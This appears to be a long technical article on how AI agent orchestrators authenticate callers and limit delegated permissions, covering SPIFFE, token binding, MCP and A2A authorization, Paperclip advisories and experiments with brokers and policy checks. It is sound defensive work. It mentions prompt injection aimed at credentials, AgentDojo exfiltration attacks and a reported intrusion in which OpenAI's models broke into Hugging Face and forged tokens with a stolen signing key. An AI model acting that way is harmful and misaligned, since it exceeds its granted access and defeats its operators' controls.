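SPIFFE defines the format of these identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server, which signs identities, and a helper program on each machine, which hands them out. The helper is called the SPIRE agent, though it contains no language model.

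Suppose Larkfield rents its machines from AWS. The engineers first register the scheduler with the SPIRE server. Their entry gives it the name `spiffe://larkfield.example/nightly-scheduler` and lists the conditions a program must meet to receive that name, which SPIRE calls selectors. Here the program must run under the account `scheduler`, from the file `/opt/scheduler/run`, on one particular machine. After that, the process runs without the engineers:

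1. When the machine starts, its helper obtains an identity document for the machine from AWS and sends it to the SPIRE server. The server asks AWS whether the document is valid, then gives the helper an identity of its own. This step is node attestation.
2. The helper downloads the entries for its own machine and no others. It generates a private key for each workload, and the server signs a matching certificate.
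3. The scheduler starts and asks the helper for its identity through a Unix socket. It presents no password. The helper gets the scheduler's process number from the operating system, looks up the account and file path, and compares them with the entry. This step is workload attestation.
4. If everything matches, the helper gives the scheduler its private key and certificate. SPIFFE calls the certificate an SVID, short for SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document. Larkfield's expire after an hour, and the helper supplies replacements in time.
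5. At 2 a.m. the scheduler connects to the orchestrator. It checks that the orchestrator's certificate carries the orchestrator's name, then presents its own certificate and signs the connection data with its key.
6. The orchestrator checks the signature, the expiry time, and whether Larkfield's SPIRE server signed the certificate. For the last check it uses the trust bundle, which Evertrust, a certificate software company, describes as the certificates and public keys that a verifier uses to validate identities.
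7. The orchestrator reads the scheduler's name from the certificate, finds it on the list of callers for the document agent, and accepts the request.

Developers could easily leave out the last step. The metrics collector may also have a SPIRE certificate, because it exchanges data with Larkfield's other services. If the orchestrator accepted every certificate from Larkfield's SPIRE server, the collector, or any other internal program with a certificate, could use its own to request a release.

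The strength of the scheduler's identity also depends on the conditions in its entry. A collector on another machine can't get the identity, because that machine's helper never receives the scheduler's entry. But if the engineers had listed only the account as a condition, a copy of the collector running on the scheduler's machine under the same account would get the scheduler's identity. An attacker with administrator access to the machine could defeat stricter conditions too, since the helper relies on the operating system for information about workloads and stores their keys locally.

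The SPIRE server is a valuable target because whoever controls it can issue any identity in the company. Every caller also depends on it to renew certificates. A company with only three callers could reasonably start with a short-lived token for each, then move to attestation once it has more programs than its engineers can track by hand.

### Tokens that work only for their owner

A program that uses mutual TLS may still need a token, because a token can list permissions that the certificate doesn't. But anyone who steals an ordinary bearer token can use it. Two OAuth standards describe how to make sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a caller that can prove it holds a particular private key.

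RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS to tie a token to the caller's certificate. When the scheduler requests a token, the identity provider includes a hash of the scheduler's certificate in it. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. The scheduler then presents the token to the orchestrator over another mutual TLS connection, and the orchestrator checks the hash against the certificate used on that connection. If the metrics collector copied the token, it could connect only with its own certificate, which wouldn't match the hash. The token also stops working when the scheduler changes certificates, which happens at least every hour at Larkfield.

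RFC 9449 defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which doesn't need client certificates. The provider puts a hash of the scheduler's public key in the token. With every request, the scheduler sends a newly signed statement containing the request's method and web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. An attacker who intercepts a statement can't use it for a different address, and the orchestrator can reject any statement whose number it has already seen. But the statement doesn't cover the body of the request, so a compromised proxy could replace the task without invalidating the statement.

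*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) tests a small program that sits between agents and their tools and ties each token to one workload. A stolen token worked in a comparison system with bearer tokens but failed against this program, which also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens tried. The high rejection rate is only modest evidence, because the researchers built both the defense and the attacks and work for a company that sells a related product. Their one successful attack, which used a stolen token together with the victim's workload identity, is more informative because it shows that the protection is only as strong as the system that issues and guards those identities.

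### Requests that pass through a proxy or a queue

Mutual TLS identifies the program at the other end of a connection, which isn't always the program that wrote the request. If a load balancer ends the scheduler's connection and opens a new one to the orchestrator, the orchestrator receives the load balancer's certificate. Kasselman and colleagues recommend authenticating the request itself in such cases, using techniques from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group on workload identity. In one technique, the caller signs the request's HTTP method, target and a hash of the body, so that a proxy can't change the task without invalidating the signature.

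A queue creates a longer gap. Suppose the build system puts release requests in a queue, where they wait until the deployment agent is free. The build system adds a request over mutual TLS, and the orchestrator collects it over mutual TLS an hour later. The second connection proves only that the request came from the queue. If the metrics collector had permission to add requests, or an attacker had taken over the queue, the orchestrator could receive a forged request over an equally secure connection.

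The build system therefore needs to sign each task, and the orchestrator needs to check the signature when it takes the task out of the queue. The signature has to cover five things.

| Field | Value in a release request | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The build system's SPIFFE name | Put a different caller's name on the task |
| Recipient | The production orchestrator | Copy a task meant for a test system and submit it to production |
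| Content hash | A hash of the complete request | Attach the signature to a different task |
| Expiry | Thirty minutes after signing | Hold back a release and submit it months later, after someone finds a flaw in that version |
| Single-use number | A long random number | Submit the same task again and again |

The hash has to cover every field that affects the task, including the agent's name and any tools or system instructions. If it covered only the task text, an attacker could keep the text and switch the agent.

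The IETF group is also developing the Workload Proof Token, a signed statement that contains a recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the sender's identity token. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the format could suit queueing systems such as Kafka, but so far the specification covers only its use with HTTP. Larkfield's engineers would have to decide how to tie it to a queued task.

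A short expiry time on each task limits misuse, but the orchestrator may then reject a genuine release that has waited behind a slow one. If the build system's certificate expires before the orchestrator reads the task, the orchestrator has to refuse the task or find reliable evidence of when the build system signed it. Many queues deliver a task twice after a network fault, so the orchestrator should store each task's number until the task expires and ignore the second copy, without treating every repeat as an attack. None of this protects against an attacker who has stolen the signing key.

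*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposed adding signatures and replay protection to every MCP message. It is one person's draft, and the March version expired in September.

### What the protocols and standards bodies require

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released on July 28, makes authorization optional, so a server can comply with MCP and still accept requests from anyone. An HTTP server that supports authorization should follow OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of OAuth. The client has to send a token with every request, and the server has to check that the provider issued the token for that server. If Larkfield's orchestrator were an MCP server, it would have to reject a token issued for the document store.

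These are still bearer tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests with stolen tokens appear legitimate, and advises providers to issue short-lived tokens. It also forbids servers from passing a client's token to another service.

The July release also requires a client to use its credentials only with the provider that issued them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the client's name and version, but the client fills in these details itself, so they don't authenticate it.

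Even a properly checked token identifies the application that connects to the server, not the agent inside it. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* gives the example of 200 agents that share one host application and therefore one client identity. At Larkfield, a tool server received requests from both agents under the orchestrator's identity, so it couldn't distinguish one agent's requests from the other's.

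In a roadmap published after the July release, MCP's maintainers accept that its authorization doesn't yet suit programs very well. They describe it as built around a person who approves access in a browser, while more and more callers are cloud workloads acting without a person. They plan to finalize support for DPoP and to use workload identity federation, in which a provider accepts an identity from another system and issues a token in return, so a program needs no stored secret.

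A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that agents use to send each other tasks. The Linux Foundation describes version 1.0 as its first stable specification. A2A is stricter than MCP about whether to authenticate callers but more flexible about how. AI Era's *A2A Protocol* quotes a requirement that servers authenticate every incoming request, and lists API keys, OAuth and mutual TLS among the permitted methods. A server that gave all its callers the same static key could apparently comply. As Red Hat (2025) explained for an earlier version, callers obtain their credentials outside the protocol, so A2A doesn't control how carefully anyone issues them.

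A2A also requires a server to check each operation against what the caller may access, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). A request to list tasks returns only those the caller may see. At Larkfield, this would keep the metrics collector from finding and canceling the build system's releases, if the server could tell the two callers apart.

A2A 1.0 lets developers sign agent cards. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from the software company API7, explains that a valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent is safe. Callers still have to authenticate, because anyone who can read a signed card can copy it.

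The most demanding proposal, a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, requires every agent to have exactly one workload identifier and a credential that expires and is cryptographically bound to that identifier. It also requires that the language model never have access to credentials, so that prompt injection can't make it reveal them. The draft mostly combines existing standards, which should make it easier to adopt, but it is an individual submission and the IETF hasn't endorsed it.

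NIST's guidance is less specific. The draft by Booth and colleagues is a concept paper about applying existing identity standards to agents and doesn't set requirements for them. The zero-trust principles from Rose and colleagues leave the choice of credential to the organization.

### How 7,973 live MCP servers authenticate their callers

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one that wasn't a real MCP server.

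| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The first row is probably less alarming than it sounds, because most of the servers without authentication that the researchers randomly sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant only for internal use, and anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Its owners had relied on a network boundary that didn't exist, much like the operators of the exposed Ray clusters.

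Using OAuth didn't guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers and confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common flaw involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new program sign itself up with an identity provider. On 114 servers, anyone could register a program and choose any web address to receive its authorization codes, which the program exchanges for tokens. An attacker could register their own address and send a victim a link to a genuine approval page. If the victim approved, the provider would send the code to the attacker. In 81 cases, the provider also let clients skip or weaken a check that ties the code to the program that requested it.

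These 119 servers are not a fair sample of all 2,428, so the figures don't show that every OAuth server has a flaw. The researchers tested only servers that offered dynamic registration, and they excluded hundreds that they couldn't reach or that had strict company access controls. MCP's maintainers deprecated dynamic registration two months after the study appeared, though it still works for older clients. Larkfield could avoid this flaw by registering its three callers by hand.

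A smaller audit from August, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found that 380 of 414 servers (92%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger study. The static tokens that the auditors reported to developers were often predictable or empty, and so little better than no token. The audit also counted 687 tools that required no authentication and appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run system commands.

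Both studies covered servers that anyone could reach from the internet. An orchestrator like Larkfield's, on a private network, would not appear in either, so nobody can infer from these figures how many such orchestrators check their callers.

### What attestation cannot show

If Larkfield installs SPIRE, checks every name and signs every queued task, the orchestrator can be fairly confident that a release request came from the build system. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* explains that SPIFFE verifies the machine a workload runs on and how the workload got there. Those checks don't cover what the workload does afterwards.

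A short-lived certificate limits how long a thief can use a copied key, but an attacker who takes over the build system and stays there can keep getting new certificates, because the account, file and machine that the helper checks haven't changed.

The engineer who maintains the build system can also, without breaking in, add a step that requests last year's version for every customer, by mistake or on purpose. Larkfield could make a hash of the program file one of the conditions for the build system's identity, so a modified program would lose that identity until someone updated the entry. But the engineer who maintains a program often maintains its entry too. A build system also takes instructions from scripts that change every day, and a hash of the program file doesn't cover them. The same limit applies to software from an outside supplier, whose next update can change what a correctly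 identified program requests.

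## What should a verified caller be allowed to request?

Paperclip, an orchestrator that organizes agents into companies, had a flaw that let a stranger run commands on its server even in the mode that requires users to log in. Paperclip identified the attacker's account correctly, but it let that brand-new account do something only an administrator should have been allowed to do.

### Paperclip's self-approved key

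GitHub's *GHSA-68QG-G8MG-6PR7* (2026), the advisory for this flaw (CVE-2026-41679), describes an attack of six requests, which a script completed in under 30 seconds:

1. The attacker registered with a made-up email address and signed in. Paperclip allowed open registration by default and didn't verify addresses.
2. The attacker asked Paperclip to authorize a command-line tool. This request needed no login, and the reply contained an API key that would start working once a signed-in user approved it.
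3. The attacker approved the request. Paperclip checked that the approver had an account, but it didn't require a second person.
4. With the key, the attacker imported a company that contained one agent. The agent's settings named a command to run.
5. The attacker woke the agent, and Paperclip ran the command on its own machine.

Paperclip already let only administrators create a company directly. Importing a new company also created one, but Oasis Security explains that Paperclip accepted the self-approved key for the import. The import code didn't check whether the user was an administrator, probably because importing looked like a way to move data. The patch added that check.

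The same mistake remained in other parts of the code. GitHub's *GHSA-47WQ-CJ9Q-WPMP* (2026) reports that after the first patch, any newly registered user who knew an agent's ID could create an API key for that agent and use it to read the agent's company's data, even if the user didn't belong to that company. The code for waking an agent, a few lines away, did check that the user belonged to the company. An AI-assisted security scanner called pwnkit found this second flaw by searching for variants of the first, and version 2026.416.0 fixed it. GitHub lists 2026.410.0 as the fix for the import flaw, while Oasis Security lists 2026.416.0, so the later version is the safer choice.

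Larkfield's engineers could easily make this mistake by guarding releases carefully but treating rollbacks as routine maintenance, even though both replace the software running on customers' servers. The compromised metrics collector could then request a rollback and get last year's flawed version installed. Retrying a failed release and importing a new agent that holds the deployment credential need the same check.

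### Refusing by default

Some of Paperclip's routes, the addresses at which it accepts requests, had no check. When a request arrived without a login, Paperclip marked the sender as "none" and passed the request on, leaving the code for each route to reject it. GitHub's *GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j* (2026) lists several routes that did not reject such requests. Anyone could read the instructions Paperclip gives its agents, which describe its internal API and how agents authenticate. Anyone with the ID of an agent's run could read the issues it had worked on.

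The advisory recommends rejecting every request without a login, except requests to a short list of public routes that includes the sign-in page. If a developer forgets a check under this rule, nobody can use the route and somebody will soon complain, whereas a forgotten check in Paperclip's design left the route open, which might go unnoticed for years.

That rule would have closed the unguarded routes, but it wouldn't have stopped the attacker who created keys for other companies' agents, because that attacker was logged in. An orchestrator therefore has to refuse every request unless it can identify the caller and a rule allows that caller to perform that operation.

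### Larkfield's permission table

Larkfield's engineers have so far listed which workloads may call each agent. That list lets the support application call the document agent, but doesn't limit what the application may request or which parts of the conversation it may write. A fuller table adds both limits.

| Caller | Agent | Permitted operations | What the caller supplies | Message role it may write to |
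|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support application | Document agent | Ask a question; check or cancel its own tasks | The customer's question and proof of login | User |
| Nightly scheduler | Document agent | Request the list of expiring contracts | Nothing | None |
| Build system | Deployment agent | Release or roll back to a supported version | A version number | None |
| Configuration service | Both | Change standing instructions and tools | A change that a second engineer has reviewed | Developer |
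| Metrics collector | None | None | Nothing | None |
| Anyone else | None | None | Nothing | None |

The scheduler and the build system don't need to write any text for the model. The scheduler requests the same list every night, so the orchestrator can store the wording. The build system sends a version number, which ordinary code can check against a list of supported versions before putting it into a fixed sentence. An attacker who takes over the scheduler can then request the nightly list at odd hours, but can't tell the document agent to do anything else. If the engineers keep the list of supported versions outside the build system, the orchestrator can also reject a request from the build system for last year's version.

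The support application does need free text, because nobody can predict what customers will ask. It is the only caller in the table that can put an attacker's sentences in a user message, so the limits on what the document agent can do for it matter most.

### A separate permission for standing instructions

None of the three workloads that start tasks may write to the developer role, where Larkfield keeps each agent's standing instructions. A malicious change to those instructions would affect every later task from every caller, whereas a malicious question affects only one task. If any caller that can start an agent could also change its instructions, it could remove the rules meant to restrict callers.

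The configuration service has the opposite permissions. It can change an agent's instructions but can't start a task, so an attacker who takes it over has to wait for a genuine caller to use the altered agent. This gives the engineers some time to notice.

Paperclip's flaw involving the path to an agent's instructions file arose because these permissions were not separated. The OSV advisory describes control of the path by an operator as an expected feature, but control by an agent as a vulnerability. It recommends that only administrators be able to change the path. Oasis Security's advice to review agent configuration like code applies here, and Paperclip can now hold newly imported agents for approval.

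Some platforms also copy other fields into the standing instructions, so the orchestrator should itself build each request to the platform, using only the fields that the caller's row in the table allows.

### Why the orchestrator's own authority is not enough

Larkfield's table still lets the support application fetch a rival firm's contract for a customer, because the document agent's credential opens every file. The orchestrator checks the caller but then acts with the authority of Larkfield as a whole, which makes it a confused deputy.

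Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the problem using three parties. A client, A, authenticates to an agent platform, B, and B authenticates separately to a tool, C. Even if both connections are secure, A and C have no direct evidence about each other, so A trusts C only because it trusts B. At Larkfield, A is the support application, B is the orchestrator and C is the document store, which never receives the customer's identity.

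Longer delegation chains lose more information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an orchestrator that summarizes a user's task and gives part of it to a subagent, which then calls a tool with a credential that doesn't identify the user. The subagent may also inherit permissions it doesn't need, such as write access when it only has to summarize.

The usual remedy is attenuation, which means narrowing permissions at each delegation and never widening them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that several recent proposals agree on this and on preserving the delegation chain, but calls the agreement a design intuition shared by a small number of early sources.

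### Effective permission as an intersection

Four parties or circumstances limit what an agent should do in a given task: the user, the caller, the agent and the task itself. Its effective permission is the set of actions that all four allow:

effective permission = user ∩ caller ∩ agent ∩ task

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the items that two sets have in common. Intersecting the result with another set either leaves it unchanged or makes it smaller.

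Suppose a bakery's owner logs in to the support application and chooses "Ask about my contract". The owner may read the bakery's files and correct its address. The application may request contracts and invoices for any customer. The document agent may read every file but change none. The orchestrator limits this type of task to contracts before the model reads the question, so nothing in the question can change that limit.

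| Action | User | Caller | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the bakery's contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read a rival bakery's contract | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Read the bakery's last invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Correct the bakery's address | Yes | No | No | No | Refused |

Only the user's permissions prevent the agent from reading a rival customer's contract. The application and the agent both have to work for every customer, so restricting what they can access isn't enough to protect one customer from another. The orchestrator also has to identify which customer is making the request.

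The user's set must include more than what the user can do personally. The bakery's owner has no account on the document store and couldn't open even the bakery's own contract there directly, so under that narrower definition the intersection would be empty and the agent could never help. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) solves this by recording what a requester is entitled to cause, including actions that only someone else can perform. Its example is a payment service that moves money for a customer who has no direct access to the banking system. Likewise, the build system may cause a release without holding the credential for customers' servers.

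The same definition distinguishes two writes by Hardy's compiler. Users were not entitled to write the statistics file, but the compiler wrote it for its own purposes, so *Proof-of-Continuity* treats that write as the compiler's own action and doesn't limit it to the user's permissions. Overwriting the billing records was different because the user had chosen the file. The document agent may therefore keep a log under its own authority, but a customer's request shouldn't determine which file it writes to.

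The nightly scheduler has no user, so only three sets apply to its request. But if the orchestrator skipped the user check whenever a request named no user, a compromised support application could leave out the customer and read everything. The orchestrator should therefore record which callers act for users and refuse any requests from them that don't name one.

A compromised application could also name the wrong customer. Larkfield can limit this by requiring a token that the login service issued to the customer. The application could then misuse the tokens of customers who had logged in, but it couldn't invent a session for anyone else.

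### Exchanging one token for another

The document store also needs information about the customer. If the orchestrator provides it by forwarding the customer's token, the store, or an attacker who has taken it over, could send that token back to the orchestrator and request anything the customer is allowed to request.

*RFC 8693* defines a safer method called OAuth token exchange. Suppose the customer's login produces Token A, which is valid for an hour at the orchestrator and covers contracts and invoices. The orchestrator sends Token A to the authorization server, authenticates itself, and asks for a token for the document store that covers only contracts. The server checks the request against Larkfield's policy and issues Token B, which names the customer as its subject and the orchestrator as the actor, the party using it. Token B works only at the document store and might last one minute,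 as in the standard's example.

The store can now check that a requested file belongs to the customer named in Token B. This requires a change to the store, which previously accepted one credential for everything. If the store can't make that check, Larkfield has to put a policy enforcement point in front of it.

Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation and distinguish it from impersonation, in which the new token names only the customer, so the store can't detect that the orchestrator is acting. Both can restrict access equally well, but with delegation the store can record who acted and for whom.

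A token can also list earlier actors, nested one inside another. If the document agent exchanged Token B for a third token, that token could name the agent as the current actor and the orchestrator as the previous one. However, the standard treats earlier actors as information only and forbids services from using them in access decisions. The authorization server must therefore account for all the limits when it issues each token, because the store is not allowed to derive them from the list later.

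The standard allows the server to give a new token fewer permissions but doesn't require it, leaving the choice to each organization's policy. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) distinguishes recording a delegation chain from attenuating it, which means narrowing the permissions passed along. A badly configured server could issue a token that records the delegation history completely and accurately but grants access to every file. Larkfield therefore has to configure its server to reject requests for more than Token A allows. The server also has to require the orchestrator to authenticate when it exchanges a token, which the standard leaves to the server's discretion. Without that check, anyone who stole Token A could exchange it for other tokens.

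McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, also points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. The draft proposes one, but it was an individual submission and expired in November.

### Permissions that change during a task

Token A and Token B have no lasting connection, so Token B normally keeps working until it expires, even if the customer logs out or Larkfield closes the account. A one-minute lifetime makes this tolerable for a contract question but is too short for a release that takes two hours.

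*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a change in permissions should interrupt agents already working, because a check at the start of a long task soon goes out of date. It also warns about orphaned instances, agents that keep running after someone stops the agent that supervised them. If Larkfield's engineers discover halfway through a release that an attacker controls the build system, removing the build system's row from the permission table should also stop the deployment agent and any subagents it has started.

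*Agent-ZTA* (2026) formalizes this idea. It limits an agent's authority to the intersection of what each link in the delegation chain allows. The agent's effective authority at any moment may be smaller, for example because the system has learned that one of its components is compromised. A valid credential establishes the limit but doesn't guarantee that the agent may use all of it.

### Narrowing a token without asking the server

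Token exchange needs a request to the authorization server at every step. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes tokens whose holders can narrow them without contacting that server. A macaroon contains a list of conditions called caveats, and the service that receives it must check that all of them hold, so adding a caveat can only reduce what the token permits.

The cryptography relies on HMAC, a function that calculates a short value from a key and a message. Nobody can produce the right value without the key or work back from the value to the key. Suppose the document store has a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon with a random identifier. It calculates the first signature, *s*₀, and gives it to the orchestrator:

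*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

The orchestrator wants to limit the document agent to the bakery, which is customer 118. It adds that caveat and calculates a new signature, using the old one as the key:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "customer = 118")

It then adds another caveat in the same way:

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "type = contract")

The agent receives the identifier, the two caveats and *s*₂, but not the earlier signatures. It can add caveats by using *s*₂ as a key. It can't remove one, because a macaroon without the last caveat would need the signature *s*₁, which the agent can't calculate from *s*₂. When the agent uses the macaroon, the store starts from *K*, recalculates the chain and compares the result with *s*₂. Then it checks that the requested file is a contract and belongs to customer 118.

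A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the store could require recent proof from the login service that the customer is still logged in, so the agent would lose access soon after the customer logged out.

Macaroons are still bearer tokens, so a thief who copies one can use it within its caveats, although caveats can make the copy less useful by restricting where and when it works. In the basic design, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it. The orchestrator keeps the original, which has no caveats, so an attacker who takes over the orchestrator is not bound by any of the caveats added to later copies.

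With either method, someone has to define when one permission is narrower than another. A program can easily check that one customer's files are a subset of all customers' files, but it can't determine without help whether permission to summarize contracts is narrower than permission to read them, since a detailed summary may reveal just as much. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that attenuation needs an ordering of permissions by meaning, and that this ordering depends on the system's field.

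### Eight requirements and a broker that meets them

Dantuluri and Sundi, whose token-theft tests appeared in the previous section, assume that an attacker fully controls what an agent's model writes. They ask whether the agent could then exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it. They derive eight requirements from this and examine how far four widely used systems meet them by default.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none. The table gives the ratings for the fourth, MCP's authorization specification.

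| Requirement | MCP by default |
|---|---|
| Every delegation leads back to a person's grant of authority | Partial |
| Each delegation can only narrow permissions | None |
| A token works only for the workload that received it | Partial |
| Credentials expire quickly | Full |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial |
| Revocation reaches every enforcement point promptly | Partial |
| A tamper-evident log links each action to its delegation chain | None |
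| Code outside the model makes the access decisions | Partial |

The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. The ratings involve some judgment, and the same paper rates MCP differently on three of the eight requirements (changing keys, revocation and logging) in a separate comparison of nine standards. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so their scores mainly show how much work they leave to developers.

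In their token-theft tests, Dantuluri and Sundi used a program of about 160 lines, which they call a broker, that is meant to meet all eight requirements. At each delegation, the broker issues a new short-lived token limited to the subtask. They ran 2,000 random delegation scenarios in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent could perform all 8,100 when an ordinary bearer token was passed down the chain, but an average of 1.5 when the broker was used.

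The size of the drop from 8,100 to 1.5 depends on the test's design. The researchers chose how many actions the simulated company had, and 1.5 is the average size of the subtasks in the scenarios. The test shows that the broker enforced its limits in every scenario, and that a compromised subagent's reach depended on its task and not on the size of the company. It doesn't show that anyone could define a real task so precisely.

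Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which is negligible beside a model's response time but excludes the network connection a real agent would need to reach a broker. The tests didn't include a live language model, so they didn't measure how often the broker would block useful work. The researchers' commercial interest matters because their employer, VotalAI, hasn't released the test program for others to check.

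### Harmful combinations of permitted actions

An agent can do damage without exceeding any single permission. If Larkfield gave the document agent a tool for sending email, the agent could read a contract and email the contents to a stranger, and each action would be permitted on its own. Muruaga's system records each agent's actions during a session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. These prohibitions accumulate down the delegation chain, so a subagent can't remove one that its parent had.

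Muruaga tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the model's ability to resist manipulation made little difference. No attempts to send data or money out succeeded with the defense, compared with 75% to 100% without it, depending on the type of attack.

The result depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. In another benchmark, omitting one pair let 39.9% of data-stealing attacks succeed. Of the 609 attacks in the AgentDojo test, 18 succeeded, and 14 of those looked like ordinary work because they used the same type of action as the user's real task, such as creating a calendar event. Muruaga designed both the system and the evaluation, but has published the code and data.

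### Agents whose needs are not known in advance

The usual complaint about narrow permissions is that they defeat the purpose of an agent, which is to work out for itself what a task requires. Muruaga's results partly support this. Under the strictest settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of the users' tasks, with a loss of 18.8 points on banking tasks and 4 on travel tasks. When the test simulated a person who approved actions that had been refused only for lack of approval, the overall loss fell to 8.6 points.

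The bakery example has the same problem. The owner might reasonably ask whether the last invoice on their account matches the contract, but the agent can't answer because the limit on contract questions blocks access to the invoice.

But this objection applies to only one of the four sets, the task limit. The limits on the user, caller and agent don't depend on predicting the agent's work. Larkfield may not know which files a question will require, but it knows that the bakery's owner should never read a rival's contract. Larkfield could drop the task limit for customers' questions, and a manipulated agent could then show the owner the bakery's own invoices, which would do little harm.

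Larkfield could also keep the task limit and let the agent request more access. The orchestrator would apply a rule outside the model to decide whether to issue a new token, which would have to stay within the other three sets. Attenuation would still hold because the agent wouldn't be widening its own token. A rule might grant read access to the same customer's invoices automatically but send any request to change a file to a person. If people had to approve too many requests, they might stop reading them, so the automatic rules should cover the common, harmless cases.

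The deployment agent needs much less freedom. Before a release begins, Larkfield knows which version it is installing and on which servers, so the orchestrator can limit the agent's token to that version and those servers. If the agent needs something else, the release has probably gone wrong, and the agent should stop and tell an engineer.

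## What does a valid signature or approval leave unproved?

Suppose the build system asks Larkfield's orchestrator to release version 8.3 to every customer. The signature is valid, the permission table lets the build system request releases, and 8.3 is on the list of supported versions. The release could still be an attack or a mistake, because it depends on four separate claims and the orchestrator has checked only two.

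| Claim | What supports it | How it could be false when the signature is valid |
|---|---|---|
| The message came from this key | The signature check | Only if the cryptography or the checking code is faulty |
| The key's holder may ask for this | The permission table | The table is too generous, or the orchestrator accepts a key meant for something else |
| The holder is not compromised | Nothing in the request | An attacker controls the build system or has copied its key |
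| The content is true | A separate check of the facts | Version 8.3 did not pass its tests |

The last two claims can fail independently. An uncompromised build system could sign a false test result it received from a faulty test program.

### Stolen and borrowed signing keys

A copied key produces the same signatures as the original. In 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, forged login tokens using a key it had obtained, which signed tokens for Microsoft's consumer accounts. According to Microsoft (2023), the group used the forged tokens to get into email accounts at about 25 organizations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the victims included many of the most senior US officials managing the relationship with China.

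A consumer key should not have opened government accounts. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the board's finding that a flaw in Microsoft's token checks let the key open essentially any Exchange Online account. Microsoft's servers correctly identified the key that signed the tokens, but they didn't check whether it was allowed to sign tokens for those accounts.

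Short-lived tokens don't help against a stolen signing key, because the forger sets each token's expiry date. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they found a token-signing key among a cluster's stored secrets. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) describes this as the most important step in the intrusion because, unlike a stolen token, a stolen signing key doesn't expire. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the models could then make their own valid tokens instead of stealing them. To stop such an attacker, a company has to replace the key and make every service reject the old one.

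An attacker may also be able to use a key without copying it. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. No keys leaked, according to a security specialist quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), and the company's own systems signed the withdrawals.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that the thieves infected one employee's computer, then used it and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' machines, one of which had permission to deploy containers. Nine days later they deployed a container with a script that launched the theft. The permission to deploy containers had let them use a key they never held. Larkfield would face the same danger if the deployment agent could install software on a machine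 that signs requests.

The Straits Times' *Hackers paid US$15 to drain US$2.5b from Binance in one hit* reports that the first instruction the thieves signed moved no money but gave their software permission to act for one of Binance's wallets. About three and a half minutes later, the software moved roughly $2.5 billion in a single transaction. Turning off withdrawals didn't automatically cancel the permission, because the permission was recorded on the Ethereum blockchain and not in Binance's systems. A signature that grants a lasting permission therefore needs a stricter check than one that approves a single action.

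### Signed tokens and an independent policy

Safin and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker controls the component that approves actions and also holds the secret used to sign approvals. In their pipeline, a Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher that gathers material, then to a Validator that reviews the proposed action, and finally to an Executor that carries it out on a database of email records. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, with three random seeds each.

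Before acting, the Executor could check for a signed, single-use token tied to the task and run a policy check, in which a program outside the model independently determined whether the action was allowed. Every unsafe action went through without these checks, but none did with both on, although the Validator was still approving everything.

The researchers simulated the compromise by replacing the Validator with a routine that forged approvals without calling a language model, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily an attacker could take over a real Validator. They then switched on each of the two checks separately to see which had stopped the attack.

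| Checks in use | Unsafe actions carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

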